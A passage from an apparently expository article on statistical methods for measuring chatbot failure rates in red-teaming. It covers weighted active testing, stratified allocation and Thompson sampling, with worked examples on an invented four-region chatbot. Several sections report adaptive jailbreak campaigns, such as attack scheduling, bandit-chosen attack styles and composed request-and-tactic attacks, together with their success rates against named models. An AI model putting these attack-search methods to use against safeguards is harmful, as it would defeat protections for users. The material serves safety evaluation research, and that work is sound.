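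A team normally runs active testing only once, so it can't see how much the estimates would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues therefore estimated the method's mean squared error by repeatedly resampling the weighted results from a single run. Their nominal 95% intervals for this error, which are not confidence intervals for the failure rate, contained the true value 88% of the time. Coverage was about 94% in most runs once there were at least 100 labels.

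### Reading the answer off the surrogate

A team could instead use the surrogate to predict the result for every prompt in the pool and report the average prediction. *Active surrogate estimators* and Bayesian quadrature both work this way. The team chooses probes to improve the surrogate and doesn't need random draws or weights.

This can be more accurate when the budget is small and the surrogate is good, but any error in the surrogate's average prediction becomes an error in the estimate. Berrada and colleagues found that the approach did well in one case, a large model on the hate-speech data, and was otherwise much worse than LURE. If the surrogate is fixed, new verdicts don't change the estimate.

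Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine the two approaches. In the simplest case, the team uses a cheap model to predict the verdict for every prompt, then uses its probes to estimate how far the predictions are off on average. Suppose the cheap model predicts an average failure rate of 4% across the pool. If a random sample of real verdicts shows 1 point more failures than the cheap model predicted for the same prompts, the estimate is 5%. More generally, the method multiplies the correction by a factor λ. For each probe, the verdict y in the LURE formula becomes

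y − λ × (prediction for this prompt − average prediction for the pool).

The added term averages to zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. At the best λ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its previous value, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 64%. Useless predictions can make the estimate noisier, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1/2 as a cautious choice when the predictions are only moderately good. The method beat earlier ones in their experiments on images and tables of numbers, but they did not test it on red-team prompts.

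### When the weights become extreme

Suppose the surrogate in the four-prompt example is wrong. It gives a harmless prompt the 70% chance and the failing prompt only 10%. The estimates are now:

| LURE estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 23.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% |
| 150% | 2.2% |

These estimates still average 25%, so LURE remains unbiased. But nearly two-thirds of the time the team would report no failures, and occasionally it would report an impossible 150%. The standard deviation is 38 points, worse than the 25 points from ignoring the surrogate.

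As a precaution, the team can make some draws from the whole pool with equal chances. If it does this for 10% of draws, no LURE weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar mixture to estimate very rare errors. The team can also divide the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of probes. This *Hájek estimator* has a small bias, but it can't exceed 100%. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on models of code, uses it because it is more stable when selection chances are very unequal.

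The same problem can make LURE useless for models that write long answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), two versions of LURE failed to beat uniform random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the weights. The surrogate often gave questions that were difficult for the tested model a low chance of being drawn, so the few that were drawn got large weights and dominated the estimate.

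Their method goes back to regions. They run a smaller model ten times on each question and measure how much its answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one region, and the rest form four more, sorted by the amount of disagreement. The number of labels in each region is proportional to

size × (√(p(1−p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the most heavily sampled region gets at most five-thirds as many labels per question as the least sampled. This keeps the weights moderate even if the smaller model is a poor guide. Within each region, all questions have the same chance of selection, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed allocation that gives every region at least one label.

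With 70 labels, the method had a mean squared error up to 28% lower than uniform sampling. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average to reach the same accuracy. In a more detailed test on one benchmark, sampling each region in proportion to its size reduced the squared error by 8.6%, and the new allocation reduced it by 16.3%. Knowing the standard deviations exactly would have reduced it by 17.2%, so a better allocation could have improved the result only slightly.

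As a compromise, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes dividing the inputs into regions to protect against unreliable scores, and sampling with unequal probabilities within each region to find more of the defects.

Dividing probes into regions doesn't always make an estimate more precise, however. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence. Many of the models in the study were overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimates because the researchers used confidence only to form the groups. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they divided the labels equally among the groups and 2.46 when they divided them in proportion to group size. True Neyman allocation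 gave 2.41. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not using groups.

### How a small pilot can mislead

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that the team doesn't know. If the team estimates them from a small pilot and puts the estimates into the formula, it can allocate the probes badly.

Suppose the team starts with ten probes in each region. The chatbot has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of passing all ten in region A. If it does, A's estimated standard deviation will be zero, and the formula will allocate none of the remaining 60 probes to A, although A should get 69 of the 100. The team would then put A's failure rate at 0% and report an aggregate failure rate about 0.9 percentage points too low.

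Reusing the pilot results also biases the estimate downward. If A happens to fail once in the pilot, the team keeps probing and the estimate tends to fall toward 1%. If A doesn't fail, the team stops and keeps the estimate of 0%, so the underestimate is never corrected.

In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) studied experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. They proved that an allocation based on a small pilot can be worse than an equal split, however large the main study is. With normally distributed data and a pilot of 20 people, this happens whenever one group's standard deviation is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. With 50 people, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. When the groups are about equally variable, an unequal split offers little gain, and noise in the pilot can easily outweigh it. Occasional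 extreme outcomes make the problem worse.

In the same two-group setting, an equal split at most doubles the variance of the ideal allocation, while allocating by the pilot's estimates can increase it without limit. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) therefore proposes a rule that moves away from the equal split only as far as the evidence justifies. The rule calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. After a small pilot, both intervals are wide and have similar midpoints, so the split stays nearly equal. Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations out of n. For a red team with 2,000 probes, that would be about 160, if the advice carries over to several regions.

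Morikawa and colleagues tested allocation rules on five simulated regions similar to a red team's. Each region made up between 1% and 50% of the pool, and error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. The table shows the rules' squared error relative to that of an allocation that uses the true standard deviations, for budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels.

| Rule | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 |
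| Equal split | 1.36 to 1.49 |
| Small pilot, then Neyman allocation | 3.8 to 37.9 |
| Largest estimated gain at each step | 4.7 to 78.8 |

The paper's method, *TS-Neyman*, applies Thompson sampling to the variances. Before each probe, it draws a plausible variance for every region and picks the region where another probe would help most given those draws, so a lucky run of passes doesn't permanently stop it from probing a region. On real online comments, grouped by a classifier's confidence, TS-Neyman gave 695 of 2,000 labels to the least confident group, close to the ideal 703. The rule that picked the region with the largest estimated gain gave that group 1,506.

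Morikawa and colleagues prove that the TS-Neyman estimate converges to the true value as the number of labels grows. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a fixed allocation, whose estimate is unbiased at any budget.

In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the stronger guarantee, an unbiased estimate. They run each benchmark question a few times as a pilot, then use the results to allocate the remaining runs, with at least one fresh run for every question. They average the pilot and fresh estimates using weights fixed before the evaluation. The fresh runs are unbiased whatever the pilot showed, and the fixed weights prevent a pilot with lucky results from getting extra weight.

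They also use a Bayesian model to estimate the variances, so a question that passes every pilot run still has a positive variance. In a simplified version for the chatbot, with flat priors, the expected variance of the next verdict in A after ten passes would be (1 × 11)/(12 × 13), or 0.07. If B and C each failed twice in the pilot and D failed five times, A would get about 85% of the remaining probes instead of none. The prior affects only where the probes go, so a poor prior can't bias the estimate.

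Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, Shen and colleagues' method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 runs per question and 33.6% with 64. The gains are modest, but the method did worse than uniform repetition in only one case, by at most 2.4%.

### Prompts with no chance of selection

The guarantee applies only to prompts that the team could have drawn. Farquhar and colleagues show that if a rule never selects certain prompts, LURE in effect treats them all as passes. If the chatbot's team never drew from region B, its estimates would average 2.0% instead of 3.2%. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring prompt has the same problem, because no other prompt has a chance on that draw. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time, which is enough for the weights to work.

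Prompts that aren't in the pool are harder to deal with. OpenAI can draw its pool from past conversations, but outside testers usually have to write or collect their own prompts. Random sampling then gives them an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for their collection, which may not resemble real use. Even a company's records can't include a style of request that users haven't tried yet.

A team can estimate the aggregate failure rate accurately and still know little about a small region. Neyman allocation gives region D only four of the 100 probes, so the standard error of D's estimated failure rate is 25 percentage points. Morikawa and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of probes for every region when the separate rates matter.

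## Whether finding failures shows how common they are

Random sampling gives region D, the encoded requests, only four of the chatbot team's 100 probes. A search for failures would give it nearly all of them. If the team searches by Thompson sampling, its estimate of D's failure rate soon settles near 50%, and the rates drawn for C, the role-play region, are rarely that high. If 95 probes go to D and 5 to C, about 48 of the 100 will produce failures.

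This works well as a search, since the sampling plan based on the team's priors would find only about six failures with the same budget. But 48% is fifteen times the chatbot's true aggregate failure rate of 3.20%.

The team could try to correct the figure by weighting each region by its usage. D then contributes 0.01 × 50% and C contributes 0.03 × 20%, for a total of 1.1%. This is a third of the true rate, because A and B have no results and are therefore counted as never failing. If the team fills the gaps with its prior means of 1%, it gets 2.06%, the same estimate it had before sending any probes.

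Weights based on the chance of selection, like those in LURE, can't solve this because they can't replace verdicts that the team never collected. Thompson sampling gives region A some chance of being selected, but the probability that a draw from its Beta(1,99) prior exceeds even 30% is 0.7⁹⁹, or about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

The share of failures is also a poor measure of progress. If developers cut region B's failure rate from 20% to 5%, the aggregate rate would fall from 3.20% to 2.30%, but the share of failures in the search would stay at about 48%. If they cut D's rate to 5% instead, the search would move to C and the share of failures would drop to around 20%, although the aggregate rate would fall only to 2.75%.

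### One model, three success rates

The same thing happens with real models. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for getting a model to answer them. In each trial, an attacking model wrote a prompt from one request and one or more tactics, and a classifier judged the response. One version combined the requests and tactics at random. Two others used Thompson sampling with a small neural network that learned which combinations tended to succeed. The cautious version explored widely, and the aggressive one concentrated on combinations that had already worked.

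The table shows the share of 10,000 attacks that succeeded in each case.

| Model under test | Random combinations | Cautious search | Aggressive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The models, the judge and the library stayed the same across each row, so the selection rule accounts for the differences. The rule also affects how the models compare. Llama 3.3 failed about twice as often as Llama 3 with random combinations, but only about a quarter more often with the aggressive search. Mistral's gap over Llama 3.3 shrank from seven points to one.

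Even the 8.8% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because users don't send random combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics. But it describes a distribution that another team could sample again, whereas the 45.0% depends on what that particular search learned as it ran.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 categories of risk and has a language model write new tests based on earlier results. For every model with a baseline, these tests caused failures more often than replayed stored prompts did. Zhang, Lv and colleagues state that these figures describe what the search discovers and don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment. The gain also comes partly from rewriting the prompts, so it doesn't show how much the choice of category helped.

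### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and the measured rates must be valid estimates of them (*measurement validity*).

Their main example of an incoherent comparison is a published one in which one attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and had a scoring model pick the most harmful. For the second, they generated only one response to each request. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better.

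To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each at a high temperature, without using any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one response as harmful. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries per request, and the best had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may come from repeated tries.

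Measurement validity can fail even when both teams count in the same way. If the true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α),

where t is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses, so it reports a rate of 60%. For the first model these shares are 76% and 16%, and the reported rate is 46%. The models look 14 points apart when they are equally safe.

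An adaptive search can make this worse because it returns to prompts that the judge has marked as failures, including those marked wrongly. A team using the results should have someone check a sample of each model's reported failures.

### How much one result can prove

A search can still provide evidence about a model's safety if the team knows how the search performs against other models. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure produces a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. If the team runs the procedure n times independently and finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

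[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The evidence in bits is the size of this factor's base-2 logarithm, or n × |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|. Kaur gives these illustrative cases:

| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Runs without a failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits |
| Attack campaign that beats nearly every model | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits |
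| Attack campaign that beats both equally often | 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits |
| Fixed set of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits |

In the first case, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A team that started at even odds would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%. The fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, one success raises the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A success leaves the odds unchanged if the rate is 90% for both. A red team that breaks a model using a method that breaks every model has found something to repair, but it hasn't learned whether this model is worse than others.

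These calculations make skilled searching look very efficient, but the two rates are hard to obtain. To estimate q₁, the team has to try its procedure on a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes such a figure. Estimating q₀ is harder still. The team must also count runs correctly. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last, has completed one run, not a hundred. A second run has to start again with a different tester or random seed and no memory of the first.

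### The number of clean results needed

For a fixed set of prompts, Kaur turns the formula into a sample size. Suppose the unsafe model has a failure rate of p and the acceptable one a rate of r × p. To cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a fraction τ of their previous value, the team needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

independent prompts with no failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean results. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 4,602.

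The choice of τ should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are O, then τ = 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers a bad release 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs τ = 0.01, which takes 915 clean results at the 1% rate.

The formula doesn't give the chance of a clean result, though. A model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance (0.995⁴⁵⁸) of passing all 458 prompts, so if the team insisted on a clean result, it would reject about nine in ten such models. The team would do better to choose a larger sample and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

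A few failures can be reassuring. Comparing possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a single failure in 520 prompts provides 2.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would have failed about five times. One reproducible failure would be nearly enough to show that the model can produce a certain output, while hundreds of passes would be only weak evidence that it can't. Searching for failures is therefore a good way to find out whether something can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the passes.

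All of this applies only to the distribution that the test prompts come from. Finding no failures in testing places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the team can justify a link between that distribution and real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The test prompts might be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

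### The strongest results for failure-seeking

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* still provides the strongest evidence for adaptive search. Its method found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that could be found in 50 trials, compared with 24.9% when the trials were spread evenly. The tested agent handled 70 airline customer-service tasks, each with a fixed impact score from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that the agent couldn't undo. The method drew a failure rate for each task, multiplied it by the task's impact score, and ran the task with the highest product. A regression model estimated failure rates for untried tasks from features such as whether a task involved a payment.

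Much simpler rules did nearly as well. Repeating the tasks that had failed most often, with an occasional random choice, found 66.5%. Multiplying the observed failure rate by the impact score raised this to 82.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from using feedback and knowing which failures matter, and the more elaborate method adds only a few points. The advantage over an even spread shrinks as the budget grows. With 700 trials, the figures were 99.7% and, for the even spread, 81.2%.

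The experiment replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Each rule selected which recordings to reveal, so none could find a failure outside them. The researchers also gave the method the impact scores in advance and used the same scores to grade it. A team that misjudged which tasks were dangerous would get worse results. The experiment covered only one domain, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of agent.

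The paper's cost figures imply that about 44 of the 50 trials chosen by the adaptive method ended in failure, compared with about 22 of 50 under an even spread, even though the agent was the same. The even spread used 34% of its trials on tasks with no recorded failures, while the adaptive method used only 2.8%. Those trials don't help to collect failures, but they are needed to estimate the average failure rate. The paper warns that a task with few trials should count as unexamined, not as safe.

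*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which looks for errors by AI meeting assistants, also reports finding 2.5 times as many failures per probe as random testing.

### Scheduling a fixed set of attacks

A team often has a library of known attacks and can try only a few on each harmful request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies what order to try them in. The library had 30 attacks, and the tester tried up to five on each request, stopping at the first success. One rule ranked the attacks by their past success rates on other requests. A second started from the same rates and updated them by Thompson sampling. A third had a language model rank the attacks for each request and adjusted the ranking using the results so far.

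The table below shows the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The middle column shows results without the past success rates, which leaves the first rule with a random order. The last column shows results with those rates and with the addition of Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content.

| Rule | No added defence | No added defence or past rates | Llama Guard added |
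|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates only | 77.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 64.0% | 25.4% |
| Language model with feedback | 79.8% | 61.0% | 34.6% |

Feedback helped little when past rates predicted current ones well, but it helped a lot when past rates were missing or out of date. Llama Guard changed which attacks worked best. The attack previously ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most successful.

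A team that measured a defence using only the old ranking would overestimate its protection, because the team would be trying the wrong attacks. It would conclude that Llama Guard cut successful attacks by 58 points, whereas the drop was about 45 points with the third rule.

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker for each of ten styles taken from Rainbow Teaming, such as slang and role-play. A bandit algorithm then chose which attacker to use next. With ten tries per request, the best version succeeded on 93.3% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 82.4% for an earlier method. With a single try, it succeeded on 29.8%, compared with 48.2% for the earlier method, because it used some of its tries to explore. These figures count any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the trained attackers succeeded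 55.8% of the time when the style was random and 58.7% when the bandit chose it, so most of the improvement there came from training the attackers.

In results from Ziakas and colleagues, the styles the bandit preferred depended on the algorithm, which casts doubt on their suggestion that these preferences reveal each model's particular weaknesses. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, an algorithm that chose the style whose success rate could still plausibly be the highest used historical scenarios most, in 34.7% of attempts, and uncommon dialects in 10.3%. Another algorithm, which usually repeated the most successful style so far, used uncommon dialects in 71.3% of attempts and historical scenarios in 5.7%. If two styles both work well, early luck can decide which one the search keeps using. Testing every style an equal number of times would give a better comparison.

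Searching for failures comes closer to measuring the relevant risk when the danger is a determined attacker, because the attacker also searches for weak points. How often a prompt occurs in ordinary use then matters little. The attack success rate within a fixed number of tries is meaningful in this case, provided that testers give every model the same number of tries and report which attacks were available. It will still understate the risk if real attackers are better at searching than the testers.

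### Probes that could change a decision

A probe's *value of information* is how much it is expected to improve a decision. The number of failures a probe finds and the amount of information it provides don't show whether it is worth running. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, define value of information for a firm that tests an AI agent and repairs it. The value of a batch of tests is how much the firm's expected loss falls when it chooses its repairs after seeing the results instead of before. If the firm would make the same repairs whatever the results, the tests have no value, however precise they are.

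Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored its recordings about every two weeks from March to August 2026, but the firm changed the live system only three times. The firm may have found failures faster than it could fix them, or it may have chosen to bundle changes into a few releases. If it couldn't keep up with repairs, finding failures faster would have done little to improve the agent.

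Suppose the team will release the invented chatbot only if its estimated aggregate failure rate is below 3%. The current estimate is 2.06%, so the team would release it. A failure in region A would change the estimate more than any other single result, but would raise it only to 2.94%. No single probe can change the decision, so each probe on its own has zero value for that decision, even though every probe has a positive expected information gain.

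A batch of probes can have value even when a single probe does not. The table shows which results from 100 probes in one region would stop the release, and how likely the team currently thinks those results are.

| Region probed | Failures needed in 100 probes | Chance, by the team's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary requests | 4 | 6.2% |
| B: less common languages | 33 | less than one in a billion |
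| C: role-play | 55 | 1.3% |
| D: encoded text | impossible | 0% |

Even if all 100 probes in D failed, the estimate would rise only to 2.55%, so probes there are no use for this release decision. Yet the rule that maximised information about every regional rate put more than half of its first 224 probes in D, and a failure-seeking search would put nearly all of its probes there.

Probes in D would matter a great deal if the team also refused to release a chatbot that explained how to make weapons in response to more than 60% of encoded requests. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that whether a weakness should block a launch depends on how often users encounter it and how serious the consequences are, and that rare but damaging failures can be enough to block one.

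The calculation is reliable only if the beliefs that go into it are accurate. Failures in region B bring the chatbot's true aggregate failure rate to 3.20%, so the team should not release it. But the prior for B, copied from A, makes probes in B look useless. With B's true failure rate of 20%, it would take about 470 probes there to push the estimate above 3%.

### Matching the rule to the goal

A search for varied failures is the natural choice for repair, because developers can fix a failure without knowing how often it occurs. Frequency and severity matter when developers can't fix everything. Probes chosen to be informative about each region's failure rate would then help them decide which region to repair first.

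To compare two models, a team should test both on the same random sample of prompts, with the same number of tries, and check the judge's errors on each model. A search that adapts to each model would give them different tests. To compare resistance to attack, the team should instead run the same search procedure on both models with the same budget, and repeat the whole search several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

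To certify that a failure rate is below a threshold, the team needs to sample probes randomly, with known probabilities, from a pool that represents the intended use. Choosing probes by expected information gain about the aggregate rate can be more efficient, but the certificate then depends on the prior. An attack campaign could also support certification if the team had measured how often the campaign succeeds against safe and unsafe models.

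Most red teams have more than one of these goals and will want to split the budget. If the team sampled 2,000 probes at random, allocated by its prior means, it would estimate the chatbot's aggregate failure rate with a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points and find about 120 failures. If it used half of the probes for a failure-seeking search instead, the standard error would rise to 0.48 points, but the search alone would find nearly 500 failures, mostly in region D.

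An even split seems to give the search too many probes, because developers will probably learn little from the five-hundredth failure on encoded text. Giving the search 200 probes would still produce about 100 failures and would raise the standard error only to 0.36 points. A search that rewarded variety could make better use of a larger share, especially if it reached region B.

The team has to keep the search results out of the average, but it can use them to decide where to sample next. If the search finds several failures in region B, for example, that is a good reason to draw more random prompts there. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the team sets the new allocation before drawing the fresh sample and every prompt could be selected.

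None of these splits would settle the release decision. The true rate is 0.2 points above the threshold, which is less than one standard error even if the team uses all 2,000 probes for sampling. The team would need about 23,000 probes for that gap to equal two standard errors.

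## What happens when the surrogate model is wrong

Most of the chatbot team's trouble so far has come from region B, where the prior has two errors. Its mean is 1% instead of 20%, and the team is far too sure of it. A surrogate model can also go wrong by treating unlike prompts as similar, or by being trained on a judge's incorrect labels. These errors affect the choice of probes in different ways, and fixing one can make another worse.

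### A wrong guess and false confidence

Suppose the team had guessed 1% for region B but given that guess the weight of only two observations, using a Beta(0.02, 1.98) prior. If the target is the aggregate rate, a first probe in B then scores 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, more than in any other region, so the team starts there. If the model fails that probe, the estimate for B jumps to 34% and most of the next two dozen or so probes go there. If the model passes, B gets another probe two turns later.

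With the Beta(1,99) prior, the mean is just as wrong, but the team runs about 1,700 probes elsewhere before it tests B. The team also needs much more evidence to change its estimate. After two failures in ten probes, a team with the weaker prior would put B's failure rate at 17%, while a team with the stronger prior would put it at 2.7%.

Meanwhile the team grows more certain of a wrong estimate. If the results in the other regions match their true rates, by the time B gets its first probe the team estimates the aggregate failure rate at 2.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points. The true rate of 3.20% is more than four standard deviations above that estimate.

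### Prompts that only look alike

A Gaussian process can create false confidence about untested prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for weapon instructions in Welsh, and another presents the same request as a chemistry lesson. The developers have trained the chatbot to refuse the first, but it answers the second 80% of the time. As before, the team expects a 20% failure rate for each, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

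Say the prompts are two length scales apart, which gives them a covariance of 0.005. Ten passes on the first prompt then lower the predicted failure rate for the second from 20% to only 18%. If the team sets the length scale to twice its correct value, the covariance rises to 0.024, and the same ten passes lower the prediction to 11% and the standard deviation to 17 points. The value of testing the second prompt, measured by the expected fall in the variance of its failure rate, is then 43% lower than with the correct length scale.

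A length scale that is too short does less harm than one that is too long. The team learns less about each prompt from its neighbours and so needs more probes, but the surrogate's predictions for untested prompts stay close to the prior.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. The measured rate is

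0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%,

or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the reported failures are harmless responses, and more probes only make the estimate of 2.9% more precise.

If the team knows the share of failures that the judge catches, t, and the share of harmless responses that it flags, f, it can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

Here that is (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to f. If the team assumes f is 2%, it will estimate a failure rate of 0.4% when f is really 1.5%, and 1.6% when f is really 2.5%. To estimate f with a standard error of half a percentage point, someone would have to check the judge's verdicts on nearly 800 harmless responses.

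A more careful approach treats the judge's error rates as unknowns too. Huan and colleagues describe this as adding "nuisance" parameters to the statistical model and averaging over them. The margin of error then includes uncertainty about the judge. This works only for errors the team has thought of, so Huan and colleagues call such approaches a partial solution at best.

Adaptive choice can also draw probes toward regions where the judge is often wrong. Suppose two regions have the same usage weight and a true failure rate of 1%, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses in the first and 20% in the second. The second region appears to have a failure rate of 20.7%, so Neyman allocation gives it 2.4 times as many probes as the first, and a failure-seeking search would give it nearly all of them.

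A few wrong labels can make active testing fail, as happened in the film-review test by Berrada and colleagues. Removing the 45 sentences with the highest losses from the pool of 10,000 reduced the problem, and removing the top 136 solved it. About two-thirds of those 136 had wrong labels, so roughly 90 bad labels seem to have been enough to spoil the evaluation. Weighting may have made this worse, because a confident surrogate gives an easy sentence a low chance of selection. If that sentence is selected and its label is wrong, it has both a large loss and a large weight.

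### Why adaptive choice can deepen an error

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, argue that Bayesian experimental design is especially vulnerable to a wrong model because it uses the model both to decide which data to collect and to interpret them. The design calculation accounts for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about whether the model is right, so it can keep choosing similar experiments and produce a poor dataset.

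Suppose users of the chatbot mix plain text and cipher in every proportion equally often. The failure rate is 60% × x², where x is the share of a request that is in cipher. This gives 0% for plain text, 15% for half-encoded requests and 60% for fully encoded ones, with an average of 20%. The team's surrogate model assumes that the rate rises linearly with x.

Probing a straight line at its two ends gives the most information about it, so the team sends 500 probes of plain text and 500 of fully encoded text. The fitted line runs from a 0% failure rate to 60% and averages 30%, with a standard error of about one point. More probes at the ends would make this estimate look more precise without revealing that the true failure rate follows a curve. If the team had instead chosen its 1,000 probes at random and fitted a straight line, the line's average would have been close to the true average of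 20%, because a least-squares line matches the average of the data used to fit it. The straight line is the wrong shape in both cases, but it makes the average badly wrong only when the team also uses it to choose the probes.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse this problem for models trained on actively chosen data, which no longer follow the population's distribution and so bias the fit. They find that this bias hurts models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help models with very many, such as neural networks.

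*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains the difference by separating two kinds of bias. *Statistical bias* comes from an unrepresentative sample and is present whatever the model's parameters are. *Overfitting bias* comes from scoring a model on the same data that trained it, which makes it look better than it is. Flexible models are prone to overfitting, and Farquhar and colleagues found that an unrepresentative sample can partly curb it.

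A red team that uses a neural network as its surrogate may get better predictions by leaving the training data unweighted. The team still needs weights such as LURE's to estimate the failure rate, because the raw share of failures isn't a good estimate of it.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) cites earlier work by Sloman and colleagues, among other evidence, to show that a wrong model can lead to uninformative or misleading designs. In the paper's own example, an experimenter tries to locate two objects by measuring signal strength at chosen points. With an accurate model, the standard method concentrates its measurements around the objects. When some measurements are corrupted, it explores poorly and fails to locate both.

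### When earlier models are a poor guide

ProEval builds its prior from other models' results, so a poor choice of models can make its estimates inaccurate. Huang and colleagues built priors for the maths benchmark GSM8K from different pairs of earlier models. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as those from the best, and the best pair depended on which model was being tested.

The factor of 100 somewhat exaggerates the danger because it compares extremes, and the best pair may have come close to the right answer partly by luck. Two models also provide very little data for a prior. When Huang and colleagues used all the earlier models without removing unsuitable ones, the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

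Their results are more worrying for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model that behaved unlike most of the others. The table shows the errors in percentage points when the budget is 1% of the questions.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Old scores, random probes | Old scores, chosen probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.6 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Jigsaw | 8.9 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 10.5 | 16.4 | 13.7 |
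| StrategyQA | 8.8 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| SVAMP | 8.3 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| ToxicChat | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 7.6 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

ProEval did worse than random sampling on four of the seven datasets when it used the prior from old scores. Choosing the probes offset much, but not all, of the harm from the prior.

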